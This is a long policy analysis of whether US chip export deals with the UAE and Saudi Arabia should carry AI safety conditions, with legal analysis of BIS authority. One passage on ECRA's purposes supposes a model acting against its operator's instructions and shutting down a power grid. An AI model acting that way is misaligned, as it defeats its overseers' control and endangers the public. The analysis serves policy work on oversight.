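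The flagship is a good open-weight model (one that anybody can download), but not a frontier one. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives it 31 points on the benchmarking firm's Intelligence Index, against a median of 18 for open-weight models of similar size. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis scored the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, at 53 each on version 4.3 of the index, and the third-best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3 Flash, at 42. The K2 Horizon score appears to come from the same version.

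In its model card, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, IFM makes the stronger claim that its flagship, K2 Horizon, is competitive with closed frontier models on agent tasks. K2 Horizon beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra on one test of agents using banking tools, but the comparison omits OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of research-level physics, K2 Horizon scored 8.6 percent, while the closed models scored between 17 and 23 percent.

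The other Gulf developers have shown less high-end capability. G42 worked with IFM and the American chip company Cerebras on K2 Think V2, which MBZUAI (2026) announced in January. It is a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model built on K2-V2. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, released the 180-billion-parameter Falcon 180B in 2023, but has since worked on small, efficient models, such as the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model described in *Falcon-H1R* (2026). Humain's capability is the hardest to judge. It offers an Arabic model, ALLaM, and received some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in December 2025, but its executives gave few specifics about their plans in a podcast interview last May that drew online mockery, according to Just Security.

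In July, Just Security described a wider shift from training models toward applying them. Saudi officials were emphasizing uses of AI over new models even before the war with Iran, and G42 was building banking tools with Spain's Santander. But in September, MBZUAI released six new models at once, so the shift is not uniform.

### Whether more chips would close the gap

A shortage of chips has probably been one of the constraints on Gulf developers, and the deals ease it considerably. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that one GB200, a slightly older chip than the GB300, is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. At that rate, the 35,000 GB300 equivalents approved for G42 would match at least 87,000 H100s. An H100 can perform just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. On those assumptions, the whole allotment, used for a single training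 job, could repeat the estimated computation used to train K2-V2 in less than two days. It could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's frontier AI law starts to apply, in about five weeks.

Deliveries have been slow, and G42 may prefer to rent the chips out. Only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI workforce trained in the country, according to a report that Just Security cited, so a war that scares foreigners away hurts the UAE more than it would most countries. Iranian missiles and drones have also hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. The same analysis found that, even with fairly mild assumptions about delay, building costs and insurance, a data center in the UAE would now probably earn less than one in the United States.

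A Gulf frontier model is possible within a few years but unlikely soon. The Biden administration's diffusion rule would have let a foreign company with strong security buy up to the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated would have left it about a year behind the frontier. That cap would have been a crude substitute for a safety obligation, because developers elsewhere would usually have encountered a dangerous capability before Gulf developers did. The Trump administration scrapped the rule before it took effect.

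Trailing the frontier also offers limited reassurance, because whether a model can help someone make a pathogen depends on what that model can do, even if better models exist. The frontier moves quickly, and Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. K2 Horizon is behind those open models too, but a lag of that kind only delays the risk.

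A better argument for leaving Gulf developers alone is that anyone who wants a powerful model without safeguards can already download a stronger Chinese one, so K2 Horizon adds little to the danger. This holds for now, but it would no longer hold if a Gulf developer released the best open model in the world, and MBZUAI's policy makes that a serious possibility to plan for. MBZUAI (2026) released K2 Horizon with its weights, code, training data and methods, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The launch announcement and the model card contain dozens of capability scores but no results from tests for dangerous abilities. An earlier card, K2 Team's *K2-V2*, warns that the base model is not optimized for safety or refusal, though that is normal for a base model and the team points users to another version for conversation.

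MBZUAI did not disclose in its announcement where it trained K2 Horizon, and IFM has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi. A condition on chips in the UAE would not cover a model that an Emirati institute trained abroad.

### American models on Gulf soil

Most of the computing in the UAE deal is for American companies, so a safety condition could duplicate tests they have already done at home. Copying an OpenAI model from Texas to Abu Dhabi does not make it better at designing a pathogen. If the developer tested it properly in the United States, a second test in the Gulf would find the same abilities.

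Hosting a model at more sites changes who might get hold of it, because each site is another place to steal the weights from. Just Security argued that the July rule makes theft harder to prevent because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. Theft can lead to catastrophe, since a thief can remove a model's safeguards and pass it on. But the remedy is mostly tighter security at the site, along with a duty to report thefts quickly. Model testing would help more narrowly, by showing which weights most need protection.

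The argument for testing is stronger if American companies start training their best models in the Gulf as well as serving them there. An unnamed US official suggested that the most powerful AI training site in 2029 could be in the UAE, according to Just Security. The weights would then be in Abu Dhabi before anyone knew what the finished model could do. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy pointed out that even with American owners, it is unsettled which country has final authority over AI systems in these data centers. A developer would want that settled before starting a training run, in case it found something alarming partway through.

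### Immature tests and limited bargaining room

Skeptics can fairly object that the tests are not ready for an international agreement. Even ordinary capability tests go out of date quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced one of its agent benchmarks and moved another, Terminal-Bench, from version 2.1 to a harder version 4.0, partly because models were scoring too close to full marks. In December, it launched a safety index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index is of limited use for open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away.

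This is a good reason not to write a named test or a pass mark into a deal, but a weaker reason to require nothing. A developer can run the best tests available and send the results to CAISI. Officials would learn something even from an imprecise result, whereas now they may learn nothing until the model is public.

Bargaining room is a more practical concern. A negotiator who asks for model testing may have to give up something on Chinese investors or chip tracking, and there are many other competing requests. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy listed an end to joint military exercises with China, limits on support for armed groups, and votes at the United Nations. They noted that linking many issues in one negotiation has costs as well as benefits. If a safety term displaced a working anti-diversion term, that would be a bad trade today, given how far behind Gulf developers are.

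Washington seems to have had enough bargaining power. In July it eased the rules for the UAE, apparently without new security commitments in return. In November BIS showed that it can tighten anti-diversion rules without a partner's agreement. Besides its controls on remote access, it imposed license requirements for advanced chips on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, as Morrison Foerster reported. Sacks called stories of chip smuggling overblown and said he knew the Gulf states would honor their security agreement, according to The National (2025). Others in government disagree, but an official who shares his view can't also argue that Washington needs all its leverage to prevent diversion.

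### What would change the answer

A full testing duty would be warranted if a Gulf developer trained a frontier model. Earlier signs could include one company gathering more than 400,000 H100-equivalents for its own training, or a successor to K2 Horizon matching the best open-weight models. The second should count even if the model still trailed the best closed models, because one could no longer argue against the duty on the grounds that better models are already free to download. The case would also be stronger if an American developer moved its largest training runs to Abu Dhabi, though the duty should then fall mainly on that developer.

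Other developments would weaken the case for a safety condition. MBZUAI or G42 could begin publishing credible tests for dangerous abilities before each release, so a condition would add less. The war could stall construction for years, or G42 could end up only renting out chips and building applications. If G42 becomes an American company, US law may give Washington a simpler way to impose safety requirements than a bilateral deal.

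The published terms do not require anyone to tell the US government when a very large training run begins. A notice requirement would be worth having even while the case for compulsory testing is weak, because without one, US officials might not learn about a frontier model trained in the Gulf until the day it is released.

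## Asking abroad for what is or is not required at home

No federal law requires American developers to do what a safety condition would require of Gulf developers. California requires the largest developers to report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and New York will impose similar requirements from January 1, 2027. A negotiator could therefore defend a reporting duty in Abu Dhabi as something American companies already accept. Compulsory testing by a government body or a limit on training would be harder to defend, because no American law imposes either.

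It would be awkward for the United States to ask foreign companies such as G42 for even a simple notice of very large training runs, because it no longer requires one from American companies such as OpenAI. President Biden's 2023 order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make companies report runs above 10²⁶ operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that President Trump rescinded that order on January 20, 2025.

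### Federal policy relies on volunteers

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, is the nearest thing to a federal testing scheme. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", and their developers can give the government early access to them. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised companies to consider allowing up to 30 days for early access in their release plans.

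Developers can also decline. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The classified process also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

Executive Order 14434, the September order on terminology, added no safety duties and did not change the scope of existing law, as Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains.

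CAISI does much of the government's testing, under agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. But CAISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one.

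The companies made broader promises in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page accord signed by Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for internal controls on dangerous capabilities, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no regulatory requirements. An Emirati negotiator could reasonably ask why G42's promise must be enforceable when Google's is not.

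Congress may eventually require AI safety measures at home. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Senate negotiators want to go further, with a draft that would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither proposal appears to have become law.

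### California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four duties: publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, posting a report before releasing a new frontier model, sending risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical safety incidents. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

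A large developer in California still chooses its own tests and limits, and it can rewrite its safety framework. But it now has to follow the framework it publishes, and the state attorney general can sue if it does not.

New York's RAISE Act differed more from California's SB 53 until the legislature rewrote it in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found that the new version closely tracks SB 53, but New York has a much shorter deadline for incident reports and higher penalties for repeat violations. It also gives its Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating"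 in New York, so it could reach a Gulf developer whose model New Yorkers use.

The EU AI Act is stricter than either. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most providers must also keep technical documentation. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market.

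The table compares the duties most relevant to a chip deal. New York's thresholds and deadlines come from PolicyRisk's summary, and its penalties come from BillTrack50's.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
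| Revenue test for main duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Testing | Developer chooses tests and publishes a summary | Much the same | Evaluation and adversarial testing |
| Notice of a large training run | None | None | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing the model will reach it |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
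| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum European penalty for a developer with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. For a company that size, the American penalties matter mainly because of the publicity and litigation that come with them.

None of the three laws would impose its frontier duties on K2 Horizon today, if the estimate of 5 × 10²⁴ operations is about right. That figure is a twentieth of the American threshold and half the European one. MBZUAI offers the model's weights for download everywhere, including in Europe, so a successor trained with a little over twice the compute could come under binding European duties well before either American law applied. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have those duties for the models they sell in Europe,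 so mandatory testing would be less new to American companies than one would expect from US federal law alone.

### How secure the state laws are

The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a lighter national standard. In December 2025 the president ordered agencies to challenge state laws that would obstruct such a standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stands unless a court strikes it down or Congress preempts it by passing a statute that overrides it.

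A House draft from June 2026 would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed at model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Preemption would make the double standard worse only if Congress put little in place of the state laws. A strong federal statute would remove most of it, because American negotiators could then ask partners to match a national rule.

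For now, the administration would be in an odd position if it cited SB 53 to the Emiratis, because it would be recommending a kind of law that its own lawyers have orders to challenge.

### Standing and pretext

No safety clause has been published for Gulf governments to object to, so any account of their objections is a prediction. They would most likely argue that a country that does not impose safety obligations on its own developers has no standing to impose them on another country's.

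This is weak as a claim about danger. The Abu Dhabi start-up's model that coaches users on pathogens would be equally dangerous whatever Congress had passed, and American inconsistency gives the UAE no reason to want it on its territory.

Inconsistency is some evidence of motive, however, and here the objection has force. The most capable models are American, so a duty that bound only Gulf developers would leave most of the present risk unaddressed while slowing companies that are trying to catch up. A government that cared mainly about market share would do the same. US officials have said openly that they want American technology to dominate. In September, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international governance structures that could constrain innovation, according to Wiley. An Emirati official could cite that speech against a US proposal to limit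 training.

Sovereignty concerns make the suspicion worse. A foreign government would learn what a partner's national champion is building from notices of training runs, and how good the model is from test results. BIS and CAISI both belong to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American industry, so a partner would want to know who sees the reports and whether their contents could reach a competitor.

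The objection is weak against incident reporting, because California already requires that of the largest American developers. It is strong against a limit on training, and would remain so even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in the form its sponsors described.

### What a supplier may ask

The opposite view is that a supplier of dangerous goods may choose its terms, and a buyer who dislikes them can decline. The UAE has accepted unequal terms before. In its 2009 civil nuclear agreement with the United States, it gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel on its own territory, although the United States enriches uranium at home. In return, the UAE wanted an assurance that no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East would get better terms. It cared at least as much about parity with its neighbors as about parity with Washington, which suggests that a safety clause for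 G42 should also bind Saudi Arabia's Humain.

The nuclear case only partly supports the supplier. American power reactors operate under federal licenses and strict safety rules, so when the United States asked the UAE to take nuclear risks seriously, it was already doing so at home. A similar request about AI models could look as if the United States were asking another country to take seriously risks that it ignores itself.

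Export controls offer a closer precedent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on renting chips, puts duties on overseas data centers that it does not put on a data center in Virginia. Overseas operators must investigate who owns or controls their customers. Those already renting large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China have 90 days to get a license to continue. The new license requirement for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries also exempts companies with American headquarters that meet certain reporting requirements.

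Operators of foreign sites evidently tolerate unequal terms. BIS justified those terms by the risk that chips or computing would reach China, a risk it considers greater in some places than in others. But that reasoning doesn't justify a testing duty for Abu Dhabi alone, because a dangerous model trained in Texas is just as dangerous.

A better justification is that Washington has less access to models developed in the Gulf. CAISI can already test models from five leading American developers because they have agreed to it. No published agreement gives it similar access to MBZUAI's or Humain's models. A clause asking Gulf developers for what the Americans already provide voluntarily would bring the two countries' practices closer, even though only one side would be legally bound. Using American practice as the standard would also limit what negotiators could fairly demand. If OpenAI gives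 CAISI early access to a model and keeps the final decision on release, G42 should be able to do the same.

### Whether consent settles the matter

Unequal terms are much more legitimate when the party bound by them consents. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are rich states with capable lawyers, and they want the chips enough to have promised huge investments for them. If they accept a reporting duty as a condition of getting the chips, it is hard to see how anyone has been wronged.

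A partner's consent to a safety clause would count for less if officials obtained it by threat, because the partner could fairly say that it had no real choice. BIS made threats of this kind in November, when it warned that it would consider import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion of its remote-access rule. Officials would do better to pair the clause with something new, such as a larger allocation for Humain or continued license-free status for G42 and Core42 after April 2027.

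The partner also has to know what it is accepting. Using the federal government's own term, "covered frontier model" from Executive Order 14409, would make that difficult because the NSA sets the threshold through a classified process and could change it without telling the partner. A published threshold would be cruder, but both governments could read it.

### Making the duties reciprocal

Under full reciprocity, each government would impose the same duty on its own developers. The president cannot do this alone, because a binding national testing duty would almost certainly need an act of Congress, and Executive Order 14409 disclaims any such duty. A deal signed this year could only promise that the duty would become reciprocal if Congress acted.

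Negotiators could get much of the benefit sooner by applying the duty to everyone who uses the site. Any company, Emirati or American, that trained a sufficiently large model on the exported chips would have to give notice and report incidents. Most of the planned computing in the UAE is for American companies, so they would carry much of the burden. The clause would also be hard to portray as a way to hold back G42. American companies might object that they would face more rules in Abu Dhabi than in Texas, but they already report incidents in California, so they could hardly call the requirement unworkable.

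Washington could also volunteer some transparency of its own. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear facilities to international inspection, although the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty would not require it. He was responding to complaints from countries such as West Germany that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Inspectors later visited only a few American sites, but the offer helped win acceptance for the treaty. Under a chip deal with the UAE, CAISI could give the host government summaries of its tests of American models running there, if the developers agreed. The government has an obvious interest in knowing what those models can do.

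### Borrowing from state law

Drafters could borrow wording from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which American developers already have to understand. This would keep compliance costs low and show partners that the duty was not invented for them. To avoid duplicate reporting, New York's law lets developers follow an approved federal reporting standard as long as they send the state the same reports. A chip deal could similarly accept a report prepared for California. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, California officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, so part of the reporting channel already exists.

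The revenue test and the fines need to change. A $500 million revenue test makes sense for Californian start-ups, but a state-funded institute such as MBZUAI could train a very large model with almost no revenue, and the main duties would not apply to it. Fines of $1 million would also mean little to a company backed by a sovereign wealth fund.

Drafters should copy the statutes' text into the agreement instead of referring to the statutes. If the deal required compliance with "SB 53 as amended", California's legislature could change the obligations of an Emirati company, and Congress could remove them by preempting the law. The UAE would be right to refuse that. Copying the text also spares the administration from endorsing a statute it may want overridden.

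Negotiators will soon have some evidence about how well the duty works. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature annual reports on critical safety incidents starting January 1, 2027, according to the State of California. If the first report contains very few incidents, that may be because few occurred or because the definition is too narrow, and a drafter should find out which before copying the definition.

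### Using an international standard

An international standard would suit both sides politically because neither would be submitting to the other's law. The same clause could also work in deals with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and any later partners. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* already requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards in their frameworks.

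A standard that is specific enough is hard to find. General standards for managing AI risk mostly describe how a company should organize itself, and a company could follow one faithfully without testing for biological weapons capability. The best candidate is probably the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, which covers risk assessment, outside evaluation and incident reporting. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have signed it, but Meta declined to.

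The administration suspended a technology deal with Britain over food and industrial rules, so it is unlikely to write a European code into an agreement with the UAE. Kratsios's speech suggests it would resist most other international arrangements too. Negotiators could still take individual provisions from the code without naming it. The most useful is the required notice of large training runs, since neither American state law has an equivalent.

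For a deal in the next few months, the most defensible choice is to copy a duty from state law, add the European notice, and apply both to every developer using the site. Both governments should also agree that if Congress passes a federal statute, it will replace the copied text for both American and Gulf developers.

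## Finding the legal authority for a safety condition

BIS probably has the authority to make testing and incident reporting conditions of a chip license without new legislation. Its legal case is strongest where a model might help somebody build a weapon or attack critical infrastructure, because Congress named both dangers among the purposes of export controls. The case is weaker for limits on training and for conditions that address accidents, such as a model escaping its operator's control. The main buyers in the UAE no longer need licenses, so BIS would have to impose conditions on them through their approved status or through a control on how they use the chips.

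### The purposes Congress listed

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main source of BIS's powers. It covers AI chips because they are dual-use goods, with both civilian and military uses. Other export control statutes include the Arms Export Control Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*).

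One purpose in ECRA's statement of policy (50 U.S.C. § 4811) is to control the release of items for use in the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, military programs that pose a threat, or activities "undertaken specifically to cause" serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Other purposes are to carry out US foreign policy and to honor commitments under international agreements.

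A duty to test models for biological weapons capability fits the first of these fairly well, but the controlled item is a chip, which is several steps away from any weapon. A customer uses the chip to train a model, somebody else uses the model, and that person makes a pathogen. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to persuade a court that the whole chain counts as use of the chip in proliferation. BIS has already taken that position once, in its November 2026 rule, where it wrote that large amounts of computing power can train models that help develop more effective weapons of mass destruction.

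The critical infrastructure language covers tests for cyberattack capability, since an attacker intends the disruption, but it does not cover accidents. If a model acted against its operator's instructions and shut down a power grid, nobody would have undertaken anything "specifically to cause" the damage. No listed purpose mentions loss of control over an AI system, so BIS would have to rely on foreign policy, which is a broad term but a weak justification for a technical testing regime.

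Negotiators can strengthen the legal case for a safety condition by making it an American commitment in the agreement itself, since one of the statute's purposes concerns international agreements. If the United States agreed with the UAE to supply large clusters only to operators that report incidents, a BIS rule imposing that condition would carry out an American commitment. The statute also covers "arrangements", which suggests that Congress had more than formal treaties in mind. A promise by the UAE alone probably wouldn't be enough, because the statute most naturally refers to America's own commitments.

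Section 4811 also limits the use of export controls. The government may use them only after fully considering their effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary. It must keep evaluating whether they harm American technological leadership. Congress added that unilateral controls are generally less effective when the goods are widely available from foreign sources. A critic would cite this if Chinese chips became a good substitute.

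The section's last paragraph allows BIS to use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" listed in the earlier paragraphs. Read literally, that would require a chip rule to advance every aim on the list, including military cooperation with NATO allies, and hardly any rule could. A court would more likely read the paragraph as ruling out purposes that are not on the list. Even then, a condition justified simply as "AI safety" would be open to legal challenge, so BIS should name the weapon or kind of attack that each test is meant to detect.

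### The powers, and which obligations they support

Section 4812 directs the president to control exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, whether the person responsible is American or foreign. It also covers other activities of Americans, but only those relating to a short list of subjects, including nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Training an AI model is not on the list, so BIS can't order OpenAI to test a model merely because OpenAI is an American company. But BIS can set terms for the chips that OpenAI uses in Abu Dhabi, and set the same terms for G42. This suits the approach of applying one duty to every developer on a site.

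Under section 4813 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce may require "licenses or other authorizations, as appropriate", impose conditions on US and foreign persons in connection with them, and suspend or revoke them. The secretary may also require compliance measures, obtain necessary information, create exceptions to licensing, and take any other necessary action that the law doesn't prohibit.

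Incident reports and notices of large training runs have the firmest legal basis, because the power to obtain information expressly extends to foreign persons. The information must be necessary to carry out ECRA, so the definition of an incident matters. A report that thieves had copied a model's weights would easily qualify, but a report that a chatbot had given a customer bad financial advice would not.

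A reporting duty may also need approval from the White House budget office. BIS treats its chip rules as subject to the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires an agency to get that approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. A duty covering only G42, Humain and a handful of cloud companies might stay below that number, but one covering every large data center abroad would exceed it.

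Section 4813 does not mention testing a customer's product, so BIS would have to impose a testing duty as a condition of an authorization or as a measure for compliance with some other control. The condition is the better basis, because BIS could argue that it cannot judge whether chips are likely to contribute to a biological weapon without knowing what the resulting model can do.

A training limit would rest mainly on the secretary's power to list dangerous end uses and restrict transfers for them. The statute ties that list to weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and attacks on infrastructure. The size of a training run is only indirect evidence of these dangers, since most large runs produce commercial products. BIS would need a record showing why models above the limit are dangerous and why a lesser measure, such as testing, would not be enough. A limit that ended once the developer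 completed its tests would be easier to defend than a flat ban.

The deal would also need a way to pay for testing. Under section 4815 of the U.S. Code, the government may not charge a fee for submitting, processing or considering a license application, so BIS could not bill Humain for a CAISI evaluation done as part of the license review. The deal would have to provide public funds or require Humain to hire an outside evaluator.

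### What a license condition can do

Under section 750.7 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Issuance of licenses*, a license covers only the items, end uses and parties described in the application, and conditions can limit it further. BIS relies on the applicant's statements when it grants the license.

That gives a drafter two places to put a safety term. It can be an express condition, such as "the operator shall notify BIS before any customer begins a training run above the following size", or part of the description of the end use. If Humain's supplier applied for chips to run Arabic-language services and train models below a stated size, a much larger run would fall outside the license even without a separate condition. An express condition is clearer and leaves less to argue about later.

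The applicant must tell the buyer and end users about the conditions that apply to them. In a chip sale the applicant is often the exporter, so the condition passes from BIS to the exporter and then to the operator. A start-up that rents time on the chips may not be a party to the license. The condition should therefore require the operator to include the same duty in its customer contracts.

### Rulemaking and the courts after Loper Bright

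BIS can impose a condition quickly. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make rules, normally requires an agency to publish a proposal and consider public comments. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts BIS's work under ECRA from that requirement. BIS must still notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees before amending the EAR, and explain its reasons.

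The same section exempts ECRA decisions from the APA's provisions on judicial review, with exceptions concerning penalties. This complicates the effect of *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For forty years, courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, but it based that decision on the APA provisions from which ECRA exempts BIS.

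An exporter that thinks BIS has misread ECRA therefore can't bring an ordinary APA suit. It could raise a constitutional claim, argue that BIS acted wholly outside its powers, or wait and defend itself if BIS seeks a penalty. The second argument rarely succeeds, as the Supreme Court stressed in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Few challengers would get a hearing, so courts would seldom decide whether BIS had misread ECRA, but a judge who did reach that question would probably interpret the statute without deferring to BIS.

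In *Loper Bright*, the Court also recognized that some statutes deliberately give an agency discretion, and it cited the word "appropriate" as a sign of one. ECRA uses that word in its clause on licenses and other authorizations. For a testing or reporting condition, a court would then mostly ask whether BIS had stayed within the bounds Congress set. A training limit is riskier because courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political importance. A challenger would say that BIS was using chip licenses to regulate AI development around the world. BIS could answer that foreign trade in sensitive goods is exactly what Congress gave it to regulate, but that answer would be weaker if the limit applied to American companies with no evident connection to weapons.

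Few companies may want to sue in any case. Nvidia needs BIS's approval for future sales, and an operator that accepted a safety term in return for chips would look odd challenging it in court afterward.

The exemption from the APA does not cover the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress so that it can reject them. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, describe how the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, applied the Act to a BIS press release. In that release, from May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide system of chip controls. A year later, the office determined that the announcement was itself a rule, which could not formally take effect until BIS submitted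 it to Congress. The office cannot make BIS enforce anything, so little changed in practice. BIS should still submit any general safety requirement to Congress, even one it calls guidance.

An administration can also easily abandon a rule made this way. BIS issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and a new administration abandoned it within four months.

### Conditions inside foreign data centers

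BIS has already used its powers to set terms for how foreign data centers operate. Its validated end user program lets an approved foreign company receive goods under one general authorization instead of a license for each export. In October 2024, BIS extended the program to data centers. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that an operator might have to give details of its customers, security safeguards and compliance procedures. The operator's host government also had to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure".

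Those words referred to protecting American technology, not to what a model might do. The structure is still useful because an operator and its government each made promises in return for easier access to chips, and BIS could add a safety promise to either set.

The Diffusion Rule expanded the program by creating "universal" validated end users, companies from the United States and certain partner countries that could build data centers across most of the world under one authorization. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* contrasts them with "national" ones, which could build only in specified locations. Conditions published by the Bureau of Industry and Security required universal users to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new country. Those from the United States and its closest allies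 also had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power within that group of countries. Requiring notice of a large training run would be a modest addition to terms like these.

Under the rule, a country could also get up to double its chip allocation if its government committed to protecting the chips in line with US security interests, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Negotiators could likewise offer a larger allocation in return for a safety commitment.

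Its control on model weights is the closest thing to a precedent for regulating what developers make with the chips. BIS applied the control to certain unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It also gave cloud companies a new "red flag", a warning sign that obliges an exporter to look more closely at a transaction. The flag applied when a provider helped train such a model for a company based outside the United States and 18 allied countries. A cloud company would have had to consider the kind of model its customer was building as well as the customer's nationality.

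The weight control is a weak legal precedent. BIS never enforced it, so no company had reason to challenge it in court. Its purpose was to stop rivals from obtaining weights, and a control on publishing them would raise further problems. ECRA bars BIS from restricting items protected by the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, including informational materials, and an American developer could also argue that publishing weights is protected speech.

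A firmer precedent is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect that January. BIS had presumed it would deny licenses to export advanced chips to China. Under the revision, it considers applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, if the applicant makes a series of certifications.

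Several of the certifications concern what happens after delivery. The Chinese buyer must check its customers rigorously to keep out unauthorized remote users. The applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and stipulate that the facility will manage and limit the computing services it sells, including model training, to prevent unauthorized access. So BIS was willing to set conditions on cloud services inside China, where it has far less access than in Abu Dhabi.

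The rule also requires an independent laboratory to test the chips and confirm their technical capabilities before they leave the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, carry out the tests there, have no financial interest in any party to the sale, and have the necessary expertise. It may test a sample instead of every chip.

These tests measure hardware performance, which is much easier than judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. But most of the rules on the laboratory's independence would work just as well for a model evaluator. A drafter could copy them almost word for word, and drop the requirement to test in the United States if the UAE objected to sending unreleased weights abroad.

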